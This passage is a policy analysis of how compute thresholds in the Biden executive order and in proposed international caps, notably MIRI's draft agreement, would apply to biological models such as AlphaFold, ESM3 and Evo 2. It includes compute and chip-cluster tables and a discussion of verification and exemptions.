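In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models AI companies had to report, and to update the criteria regularly (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary set the criteria, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 such operations.

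Companies had the same duties under both thresholds. They had to notify the government, describe their security measures, report who held the model's parameters, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government published its own guidance on red-team testing, companies had to include any results on whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop.

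The duties were limited to reporting. Companies did not need approval to release a model, as Paul Scharre pointed out in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The order also left open what would happen if officials thought a company's precautions were inadequate.

The biological clause may not have covered every model above 10^23. The order imposed the duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models that are useful in many contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters. But the clause that set the two compute thresholds covered "any model" above them and did not repeat the parameter requirement. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, published in January 2024, treats exceeding the compute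 threshold as enough for a model to be covered. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, describe the clause as applying to foundation models. On their reading, xTrimoPGLM, ESM3 and Evo 2 would still be covered, because each has at least 40 billion parameters. ESMC 6B would not be, although its training used more than twice the threshold compute. OpenFold3, with 368 million parameters, would also not be covered, however long its developers trained it.

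### Why biology got a lower figure

No biological model has been trained with close to 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level does not cover any of them. A government that wanted to monitor these models had to set a lower threshold for them.

The reporting requirement for these models was motivated by the risk of misuse. Tim Fist wrote in the CNAS commentary that the clause was aimed at narrow models, which he considered a clear way to do a lot of harm with AI in the near term. His example was a paper in which researchers took a system for finding drugs and ran it in reverse. This appears to be the 2022 experiment that Moulange and colleagues also cite, in which a model that generates chemicals, combined with a toxicity predictor, rediscovered known nerve agents and suggested new compounds of similar predicted toxicity. The experiment supports Fist's general concern but not this clause,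 because the model designed small molecules rather than biological sequences, so the 10^23 threshold would not have applied to it at any size.

*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives AlphaFold as an example of a biological design tool. It warns that someone could use such tools to design new toxins, or to alter a dangerous sequence just enough that DNA-order screening software no longer recognises it.

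The order gives no reason for choosing 10^23 rather than, say, 10^22 or 10^24. Scharre reports that administration officials chose 10^26 to cover future systems but not existing ones, and according to leaked information, GPT-4 used about a fifth of that. The biological threshold is similarly just above the roughly 9 × 10^22 FLOP used to train Meta's largest ESM-2 model, from 2022. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found no publicly known model above 10^26 and only one above the biological threshold. Officials may therefore have set the biological threshold just above the largest biological models of the day, but that is a guess based on where the threshold fell.

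RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, did some of the drafting. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for the section that contains the thresholds. In the letter, the committee's senior Republican attacked the order as a step towards censorship. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, recommended in testimony to Congress that companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, which may be the source of the general threshold. The letter does not discuss the biological threshold.

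### Which models exceed it

The table compares the estimates for each model with the threshold. The last column shows whether, on a plain reading, the model learned mainly from biological sequences.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Mainly sequence data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2, one run | 3 × 10^21 | 33 times below | Arguable |
| AlphaFold 2, all six runs | 1.8 × 10^22 | 5.6 times below | Arguable |
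| AlphaFold 3 | 4 × 10^22 | 2.5 times below | Arguable |
| OpenFold3-preview2, cautious figure | 9 × 10^22 | 10% below | Arguable |
| ESM-2, largest | 9 × 10^22 | 10% below | Yes |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 9.4 × 10^22 | 6% below | Yes |
| ESMC 6B | 2.37 × 10^23 | 2.4 times above | Yes |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times above | Yes |
| ESM3, largest | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times above | Yes |
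| Evo 2, largest | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 times above | Yes |

AlphaFold 2 is below the 10^23 threshold on any reasonable count. Even if all six training runs had used the chips at peak speed, their total compute would be less than half the threshold.

AlphaFold 3 is less certain to have stayed below 10^23 operations. On the hardware that estimates usually assume, it would have passed that threshold only if the chips had averaged more than 72% of their peak speed, which is implausible for a model of this kind. But DeepMind has not confirmed that hardware, and two and a half times as much chip time would be enough to reach the threshold. Including the computation used to generate the predictions in its distillation set could also bring the total to about 10^23, and the order did not specify whether developers had to count computation used to make training data.

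Whether OpenFold3-preview2 exceeds the 10^23 threshold depends on the estimation method. Assuming the customary 40% utilisation gives 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would require a report, but counting operations gives a figure nearer 10^22, which would not. The choice of method doesn't matter for biological models at a threshold of 10^26, but at 10^23 the usual uncertainty in an estimate is larger than the distance between several models and the threshold.

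Epoch AI surveyed the field in January 2024 and found xTrimoPGLM over the threshold and more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of the threshold. xTrimoPGLM's Chinese developers had finished training it in June 2023, four months before the order. The order imposed duties on American companies, so the biological clause probably applied to no existing model at first.

ESM3 is the clearest case of a model that the order covered. An American start-up released it in 2024, while the order was in force. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, the month after the revocation. Its developers had almost certainly trained it before the revocation, but they were led by the Arc Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the order required "companies" to report.

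A US rule can still cover most of the large models. *AI and biosecurity*, an August 2024 *Science* article by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, reports that 58% of 59 publications on biological models had at least one author who worked in the US, as did 18 of the 20 models with the most training compute.

### What counts as primarily biological sequence data

The order defined neither "primarily" nor "biological sequence data", so it is unclear whether AlphaFold counts as a model trained primarily on such data. Its developers could argue that it learns from structures, since every correct answer it was trained on is a set of atom positions.

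However, AlphaFold 2 trains mostly on sequence data. A crop of 256 amino acids with 128 aligned sequences contains 32,768 letters. The structure of the same crop has about eight atoms per amino acid, leaving out hydrogen, and three coordinates per atom, or roughly 6,100 numbers. By that measure, there is about five times as much sequence data as structure data. DeepMind also trained the network to fill in hidden letters in the alignment, a task also used to train protein language models. Three quarters of the final model's training examples started as sequences without an experimental structure. Epoch AI includes AlphaFold 2 in its dataset of biological sequence models.

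The argument for covering AlphaFold 3 is weaker than for AlphaFold 2, because AlphaFold 3 does far less computation on the alignment and also learns from drugs and other small molecules that have no sequence. A regulator could reasonably have covered or excluded either model. The decision would not have affected AlphaFold 2, which is under the threshold, but it would matter for OpenFold3-preview2 and any larger structure predictor.

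Whether the language model's training compute counts would also matter for ESMFold2, whose folding module alone is probably under the threshold. If the language model is included, the total is over the threshold and most of that compute was used to learn from sequences, so the clause would clearly apply.

Bloomfield and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing to cover models trained on "biological sequence and/or structure data". That wording would clearly include AlphaFold, but they combine it with a much higher compute threshold.

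### The Galactica gap

The word "primarily" also excluded some models trained on a great deal of biological data. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters that Meta trained on scientific text in 2022. Training took more than 10^23 operations, and the data included UniProt and RefSeq, two large databases of biological sequences. Because most of the data was text, Galactica probably fell outside the biological clause, and it was far below the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

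The gap widens as general models grow. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical model trained with 10^25 FLOP on about ten trillion tokens. Its training data could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still be mostly non-biological. At the average length in xTrimoPGLM's dataset, about 213 amino acids, those sequences would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, or 15% of the total. Training on them would then take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 15 times the biological threshold and more than xTrimoPGLM's entire training used, yet the developer would not have had to report the model. Epoch AI warns that such a model might match or surpass smaller, purely biological models that did have to be reported.

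A developer could also have avoided the rule by deliberately adding text to the training data. xTrimoPGLM processed a trillion protein tokens, so slightly more than a trillion tokens of text would have made proteins the minority, if a regulator measured the share in tokens. But this would have doubled the computation just to avoid some paperwork. The loophole mattered more for general models, whose developers mix many kinds of data anyway. It also mattered for general models later adapted to biology. For example, Epoch AI mentions a version of Meta's LLaMA that researchers fine-tuned on instructions about proteins, which was not trained primarily on biological sequences.

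### Whether compute is the right test for biological risk

Moulange and colleagues argue that many biological design tools are too cheap for compute controls to work. They contrast RoseTTAFold's $10,000 training run with a reported $63 million for GPT-4. Only a few companies can afford to train a model like GPT-4, and a government can keep track of them. University groups and start-ups in many countries build structure predictors and protein design tools, and they usually publish their code and parameters. Moulange and colleagues therefore prefer measures that work for models of any size, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, identity checks on users and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

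This is a good argument against relying on a compute threshold to catch small tools, but a weaker one against using a threshold for the largest models. Evo 2 took more than a thousand times as much compute to train as RoseTTAFold, and few groups can train a model of that size.

A threshold of 10^23 is low enough to affect a lot of developers. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler use, a run of 10^23 operations costs around $70,000, which many research grants would cover. They warn that a threshold for a particular field may be impractical if too many developers can reach it. They also note that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general models.

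Their other condition is a strong link between compute and risk. Protein language models come closer to meeting it than structure predictors do. According to Epoch AI, the language models have benefited greatly from more parameters and more compute, and xTrimoPGLM beat the largest ESM-2 on most benchmark tasks. But a higher score on such tasks does not make a model more dangerous. Pannu and colleagues regard the shortage of functional data, which records what a sequence does, as a barrier to more capable models. Training for longer on the same sequences can't fix that shortage.

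Bloomfield and colleagues, several of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, take the data into account. They would initially regulate two groups of models:

- models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computational resources, for which they suggest the order's general figure of 10^26 operations;
- models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread.

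Developers of these models would have to submit them for an independent safety evaluation before release, and a federal agency could impose restrictions. These duties are much heavier than the order's, and the compute figure is a thousand times higher. Evo 2 and ESM3 would be exempt unless their training data counted as sensitive, and so would every AlphaFold model. The proposal would also narrow the gap illustrated by Galactica, since a general model above 10^26 trained mostly on text would qualify if it had also learned from enough biological data. A weakness of the proposal is that someone has to decide which data is sensitive, and the article does not say how much compute a model trained on such data would need before the rule applied.

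Events after the release of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, support the emphasis on data. As a precaution, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. They then published the model's parameters. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans, though these were benign. Further training of this kind often takes much less compute than training a large new model, so it is unlikely to reach a compute threshold, but a rule about sensitive data could cover it.

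Other biosecurity researchers would rather test what a model can do. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), writing for the non-profit SecureBio, suggested to the US standards agency that it set capability thresholds for each type of biological tool. They were especially concerned about tools that could predict a virus's pandemic potential from its sequence, because an attacker could then skip many laboratory experiments. Pannu and colleagues would start with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. Of the worrying capabilities they listed, scientists had fully achieved and validated only one, designing virus variants that evade immunity. Their paper also found that no independent group had published a biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

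Capability tests track the actual danger much more closely than compute does, but they cannot give early warning. The best argument for a low compute threshold is that it lets a government learn of a model before training starts, in time to arrange tests. Early notice is especially valuable in biology because developers release the parameters of most models and nobody can recall them afterwards. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to cover, since their capabilities are the hardest to predict. In 2023 a threshold of 10^23 operations covered roughly those models in biology, and a developer covered by mistake only had to file reports.

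The 10^23 threshold was meant to pick out the most advanced biological-sequence models, but it would soon have covered fairly ordinary ones unless the Secretary of Commerce had used the power to raise it. Epoch AI found that the compute used for such models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, the successor to a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute would reach the threshold in little more than a year.

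### What became of the rule

The Commerce Department first sent a compulsory survey, in January 2024, to companies it believed were developing large AI models. In September it proposed a permanent regulation (Federal Register, 2024). Developers would have to notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days.

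The proposed regulation did not include the 10^23 threshold for biological-sequence models. The department said in the accompanying notes that it would deal with models above that threshold in "a separate survey", but gave neither a date nor a reason. One possible reason is the kind of developer involved. The department expected its regulation to affect no more than 15 companies, all rich, and concluded that small organisations would not be affected because they could not afford the necessary computing power. That reasoning does not hold for the 10^23 threshold, which a $70,000 training run could cross.

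The proposal's definition of a "company" also included universities and research centres. If the department had used the same definition in its biological survey, non-profit developers such as the Arc Institute would have had to reply. Replying could have taken a small laboratory considerable work. The department estimated that responses under the main regulation would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or more than 300 hours each if 15 companies shared the work.

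President Trump revoked the order before the department had made the regulation final. Pannu and colleagues note that this ended the duty to report models above either threshold. The California and New York laws that later adopted the 10^26 figure have no lower threshold for biology. In Europe, the 10^23 figure in the Commission's guidelines helps identify general-purpose models and is unrelated to biological risk. The AI Act exempts models used exclusively for scientific research.

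The order had also required institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a later directive, Executive Order 14292, renewed that requirement, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for the government to enforce it instead of trusting institutions to comply. Suppliers screen a design when someone tries to have it made into DNA, so screening works the same way whether the design came from AlphaFold, Evo 2 or no AI model. Bloomfield and colleagues support screening but do not think it is enough, because a skilled person can make short pieces of DNA with long-established chemical methods and join them into a complete viral genome.

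## Proposed caps on training runs and on chips

The laws described so far create duties for developers but let them train models of any size. Several proposals would forbid large training runs. One of the strictest, a draft treaty from November 2025, sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP. AlphaFold 2 used about 1/330 of that amount and AlphaFold 3 used 1/25, while ESM3 used 7% more than the cap and Evo 2 used more than twice the cap. The draft would also require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, a threshold that AlphaFold 3 probably exceeded.

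### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Its Technical Governance Team wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as an example of how governments could do this. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would carry out inspections and update the technical rules.

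The draft sets three limits on training:

- It forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- It forbids post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training means further training of a model after its initial training, and includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- It requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

Developers could carry out smaller runs without telling anyone.

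MIRI calls these numbers best guesses. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting the cap too high could be disastrous, so MIRI would rather set it too low than too high. It chose 10^24 FLOP because that is slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI does not expect models under the cap to be dangerous with current algorithms, but it wants a buffer because better algorithms and data make models more capable at the same compute. It would prefer to limit capabilities directly and uses compute as the available proxy.

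The lower limits have more practical reasons. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. The coalition could not stop people from using these models, but it could stop large modifications by limiting post-training. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, so a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that level by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless. Monitoring runs above that level would also show the coalition whether models were becoming more capable without using more compute.

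MIRI's reasoning is about general-purpose models. Evo 2 predicts DNA and cannot write code or plan, but its training took compute on a similar scale to DeepSeek-V3's, so a cap chosen to stop models like DeepSeek-V3 would also stop Evo 2. MIRI gives no reason to think that a genome model of that size brings superintelligence closer.

### What the draft provides for narrow systems

The draft does not mention AlphaFold, but its definition of AI is broad enough to cover a structure predictor. MIRI concedes in its notes that the definition may be too broad and says it would like to exclude "obviously-safe computer systems" such as spellcheckers and image recognition. Negotiators could also exclude structure prediction.

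Article VIII restricts only AI research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, including drug discovery and medical diagnostics, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Research on AlphaFold-class tools fits that description well. However, the training limits in Article IV still apply. A biologist could lawfully design a successor to Evo 2 and publish the design, but would need an exemption to train it with more than 10^24 FLOP.

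Article IV lets the Technical Body "authorize specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the provision as covering specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. AlphaFold would be a good candidate, since drug developers use it. But no developer has a right to a carve-out, and either the United States or China could veto one.

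If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, an earlier version of the text, required two thirds of the 15-member Executive Council to vote for a carve-out, or ten members if all of them voted. It also treated an ordinary monitored run as approved if the inspecting agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period. The November draft has no such deadline, so a developer could wait indefinitely for permission to train the next AlphaFold.

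### How the biological models would fare

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^22 | Compared with 10^24 | Treatment of a new run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2, one run | 3 × 10^21 | 3.3 times below | 330 times below | Free |
| AlphaFold 2, all six runs | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1.8 times above | 56 times below | Free if counted separately |
| AlphaFold 3 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 times above | 25 times below | Needs approval |
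| OpenFold3-preview2, cautious figure | 9 × 10^22 | 9 times above | 11 times below | Needs approval |
| ESM-2, largest | 9 × 10^22 | 9 times above | 11 times below | Needs approval |
| ESMC 6B | 2.37 × 10^23 | 24 times above | 4 times below | Needs approval |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 60 times above | 1.7 times below | Needs approval |
| ESM3, largest | 1.07 × 10^24 | 107 times above | 7% above | Forbidden |
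| Evo 2, largest | 2.25 × 10^24 | 225 times above | 2.25 times above | Forbidden |

A single AlphaFold 2 run would need no approval, because DeepMind's chips would have performed fewer than 10^22 FLOP even at peak speed. The project as a whole is a less clear case, because the draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings. Four full-length AlphaFold 2 runs come to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so a team that repeatedly trained the full model to compare designs might have to report the whole series.

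AlphaFold 3 passes 10^22 FLOP on the usual estimate. It would fall below that only if DeepMind's chips averaged less than 7% of their peak speed. Such low utilisation is less implausible than it sounds, because the operation count for OpenFold3-preview2 implied about 2%. OpenFold3-preview2 took either 7 × 10^21 or 9 × 10^22 FLOP, depending on the method, and would be exempt only under the lower estimate. The draft requires a report before the run begins, when nobody has measured the utilisation, so a careful laboratory would report a run of this kind.

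To get approval, the developer would submit all its training code and data with an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. After training started, the developer could make only small modifications that the Technical Body had approved in advance. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its capabilities looked worrying.

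Inspectors would also check that the run used only techniques on an approved list. This list could slow structure prediction more than the paperwork would. AlphaFold 3 replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion module. Under the draft, DeepMind would have needed that technique to be on the list before a full-size run. It could have tested the module in smaller runs first, because the list does not apply below 10^22 FLOP.

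The definition limits training runs to processes that adjust a model's parameters, which excludes the structure predictions that AlphaFold-class tools use for distillation. The computation used for OpenFold's 26 million predictions could therefore be left out of the count, however large it was.

The 10^24 cap would have affected ESM3 only slightly. EvolutionaryScale could have complied by processing about 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 1.8 trillion. Arc Institute would have had to cut Evo 2 much further. With 40.3 billion parameters, Evo 2 could have processed only about 4.1 trillion bases, less than half of the 9.3 trillion it did process. To process all 9.3 trillion, it could have had only 18 billion parameters.

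The draft applies to new training, so scientists could keep using the existing versions of ESM3 and Evo 2. They could also adapt them with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, though anything above 10^22 would need approval. For Evo 2, the upper limit is about 4% of the original compute, which is ample for fine-tuning but far too little to train a new generation of the model. ESMFold2 would also stay lawful, even if inspectors treated the training of its folding module as post-training of the language model inside it, because that training probably took less than 10^23 FLOP.

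### Limits on clusters of chips

Because a cap on training is hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are, the draft requires governments to register every "covered chip cluster" within 120 days and keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in total peak speed (about 15,800 trillion FLOP/s) or total memory (1,280 GB). Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other, or work together on a task, so a laboratory cannot avoid the rule by spreading them across several rooms.

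MIRI chose 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even at an optimistic 50% utilisation and with fast 8-bit arithmetic. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. Someone with unregistered chips could therefore break the monitoring rule quickly, but would need much longer to break the ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

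AlphaFold 2's 64 TPU v3 chips had a combined peak speed of 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That equals about 8 H100s at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, or half the limit. But each TPU v3 chip has 32 GB of memory, so the cluster had 2,048 GB, 1.6 times the memory limit. Eight TPU v3 chips match one H100 in speed but have more than three times its memory, so the memory limit restricts this older hardware more than the speed limit does. DeepMind's cluster would have had to be in a registered facility, although the training run itself would have needed no approval.

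| Model | Chips | H100-equivalents by speed | Total memory (limit 1,280 GB) | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoseTTAFold | 8 V100 | 1 | 256 GB at most | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | 64 TPU v3 | 8 | 2,048 GB | Yes, by memory only |
| OpenFold | 44 A100 | 14 | At least 1,760 GB | Yes, by memory only |
| AlphaFold 3 (unconfirmed) | 256 A100 | 81 | At least 10,240 GB | Yes |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 768 A100 | 242 | At least 30,720 GB | Yes |
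| OpenFold3-preview2 | 256 H100 | 256 | 20,480 GB | Yes |
| Evo 2, largest | 2,000 H100 | 2,000 | 160,000 GB | Yes |

MIRI appears to have added the memory test after its first version. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* measured clusters by speed alone, which would have left AlphaFold 2's chips unregistered. A note in that version says that 16 H100s is twice the limit that the accompanying book calls clearly safe. The November draft also raises the possibility of lowering the limit to 8 H100s. AlphaFold 2's cluster would then be just under the speed limit but have three times the memory allowed.

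A small laboratory could still train a model like AlphaFold 2 on unregistered chips. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for a single H100, 16 H100s would finish the initial training in 13 days. Fine-tuning would bring the total to about three weeks if it took the same share of the time as in the original. The same 16 chips would need more than seven months to repeat OpenFold3-preview2's 86,016 chip-hours. Researchers would therefore in practice need a registered facility to retrain the newer generation of AlphaFold but not the older one, so the cluster limit separates the two much as the 10^22 threshold does.

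Registration need not stop the research. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, and large data centres could stay where they are. The coalition would move clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents into shared secure facilities, where their owners could use them remotely. MIRI doesn't think this is a great burden because many researchers already rent chips in the cloud. OpenFold3-preview2's 256 chips would be in this group unless they already belong to a larger data centre. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, even within the same country, and wait for approval.

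Inspectors could limit the speed of connections between chips, because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one. Each of the 41 million protein structures predicted on the El Capitan supercomputer was a separate job, so slower connections should have little effect on work of that kind. They would slow the training of a new structure predictor on the same machine much more.

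### Other proposed caps

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. AlphaFold 3's training compute was 25,000 times smaller than this cap, and Evo 2's was about 440 times smaller. Aguirre would also limit the speed at which an AI system runs to 10^20 FLOP/s, with reporting starting at 10^18 FLOP/s. Even the predictions on El Capitan probably stayed under the reporting level. The whole machine processed 2,400 structures per second at roughly 2.5 × 10^14 operations each, or about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

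In an appendix to *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre uses a stricter count of training compute that includes data preparation and, if another AI model produced the data, the computation used to create that model. For OpenFold3-preview2, this would add the distillation set and the AlphaFold 2 training run behind it, bringing the total to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is still more than 6,000 times below the cap, so the model is under the cap with either method. The choice of method could affect whether it exceeds MIRI's monitoring threshold, which is lower.

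The cap has no exemption for narrow systems, but it is high enough that biology models do not need one. Aguirre deals with narrowness through liability instead. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even without negligence. Developers who showed that their system was narrow would face only the ordinary rules, under which a victim has to prove fault. In another chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre expects narrow tools to remain an enormous industry. But he thinks a system can be dangerous within a single field, so an expert virology system should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and takes no actions of its own.

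PauseAI, a campaign group, would allow developers to train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. PauseAI (2024) counts a model as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Every biological model discussed so far is below the first two limits, and PauseAI says it does not target narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The same proposal would require an international agency to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, and suggests a threshold of one billion parameters. This threshold would exempt AlphaFold 2 (97 million parameters) and OpenFold3 (368 million) but cover ESM-2's largest version, ESM3 and Evo 2, unless the agency applied it only to general models. PauseAI now states its public demand more simply, as a pause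 on advanced general-purpose AI.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Its published summary contains no compute figure. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own, with all frontier development in one international body and outright prohibitions instead of graduated limits. One prohibition, on AI systems improving other AI systems, could affect AlphaFold at any size. In a discussion of the summary, ControlAI explained that this prohibition covers only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. AlphaFold is a found system, and DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaFold 2 partly on an earlier version's predictions. A broad reading of the rule would forbid that step, though ControlAI probably did not have protein structures in mind.

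In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), ControlAI's founder, Miotti, renewed the call for a treaty and argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A ban on superintelligence itself would not apply to AlphaFold. But to enforce the ban, governments would need a measurable limit well short of superintelligence, and the effect on biology would depend on that limit.

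| Proposal | Limit | What it forbids | Specialised AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Any training above the limit | Covered, with discretionary carve-outs |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | Any model above either limit | Covered by the cap, with lighter liability |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or capabilities beyond GPT-4 | General models above any of these, unless safe | Not targeted, but not defined |
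| *A Narrow Path* | No figure in its summary | Superintelligence and AI that improves AI | Any trained system may count as AI |

A cap could also rise over time. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how governments might relax a limit like MIRI's in steps. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development. A single increase to 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP would make Evo 2 lawful, but it would also allow general models trained with that much compute. Governments would need an exemption to give biologists the extra compute without also giving it to chatbot developers.

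### Exemptions by purpose

A compute cap is easy to check but only roughly matches the danger. An exemption for biology would match it better, but inspectors would have to judge what a model is for. Finke notes a similar trade-off in the conditions for lifting a cap, where those that track the real risk more closely are generally harder to verify. He also expects companies to work hard to meet the letter of any condition that lets them build larger models.

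Structure predictors are fairly easy to check, because an inspector with access to the code could see that the model outputs atom positions and cannot produce text.

Protein and genome language models are much harder to check, because they learn in nearly the same way as chatbots. Software that trains a model to predict the next base in a genome could, with few changes, train one to predict the next letter of English. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the training data, which for Evo 2 contains 8.8 trillion bases. They could compare random samples with public genome databases, though a company with a large private collection of sequences would be harder to check. A developer could also encode ordinary text as DNA, using four bases for each byte. Statistical tests would expose a crude attempt, because real genomes have recognisable patterns.

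Inspectors would then have to confirm that the chips were running the approved job. The methods in MIRI's draft agreement include cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning part of a declared job to see whether the results match. Power and network measurements can help distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model, but they probably could not distinguish a genome model from a chatbot, since both perform the same kinds of calculation. Rerunning the job is a better test, but it requires the developer's code and data. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI activities from dangerous ones.

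The exemption is therefore hardest to verify for the models that need it, such as Evo 2, which took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. It is easiest to verify for AlphaFold-class tools, which are under that limit and don't need an exemption.

Drug companies would also object to showing their training data to foreign officials, which a monitored run would require. Isomorphic Labs, for example, has not disclosed what data it used to train IsoDDE. MIRI tries to limit the exposure by letting inspectors review data on site, logging their access and forbidding them to take copies, but a company might still worry about what an inspector could remember.

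The most obvious abuse would be to call a general model a scientific one. A developer could add a lot of biological data to a chatbot and apply for a drug discovery exemption. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* acknowledges that there would be "strong incentives to stretch the definition" of narrow AI. PauseAI leaves "narrow" undefined and relies on its limits for parameters, compute and capabilities. But those limits apply only to "large, general AI models", so someone still has to decide which models are general. MIRI's condition that research must not advance general cognitive capabilities also requires someone to decide what counts as general.

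A government could also misuse its power over exemptions. The United States or China could block an exemption to hold back the other's drug industry, and the Executive Council could not overrule either of them because it decides by consensus. The draft has a procedure for disputes, but the same council runs it.

MIRI would guard against abuse mainly by keeping runs that are exempt from its training cap under supervision. The chips would still have to be registered, and the Technical Body could test the finished model. MIRI also accepts that its agreement would sacrifice some beneficial uses of AI, and considers this worthwhile given the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, went further in 2023, saying he would drop an exemption for biology if it complicated matters. Aguirre avoids most of the difficulty by setting a cap so high that no biological model needs an exemption, but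 his cap also permits general models far larger than MIRI thinks safe.

The risk of abuse depends heavily on the size of the run. If the coalition presumed approval for biological models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer could misuse the presumption to train a chatbot. The draft already allows models of that size with inspectors' approval, so the developer would gain little except less scrutiny. The presumption would remove much of the delay for AlphaFold 3 and its successors while reducing safety only slightly. Above 10^24 FLOP, the same deception would produce a model that the agreement is meant to prevent, so an exemption for the next Evo would need much closer inspection.

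## Whether the gap will last

MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is 25 times the training compute of AlphaFold 3. Lowering the cap would threaten AlphaFold-class tools more than their own growth would. If governments lowered it sixfold a year to keep up with better algorithms, the margin would disappear in about 1.8 years, or in about 1.25 years if the training compute of structure predictors also kept growing at its recent rate. If the cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP, that growth would take about four years to reach it, and structure prediction may not need that much compute.

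### Why a cap on general AI has to fall

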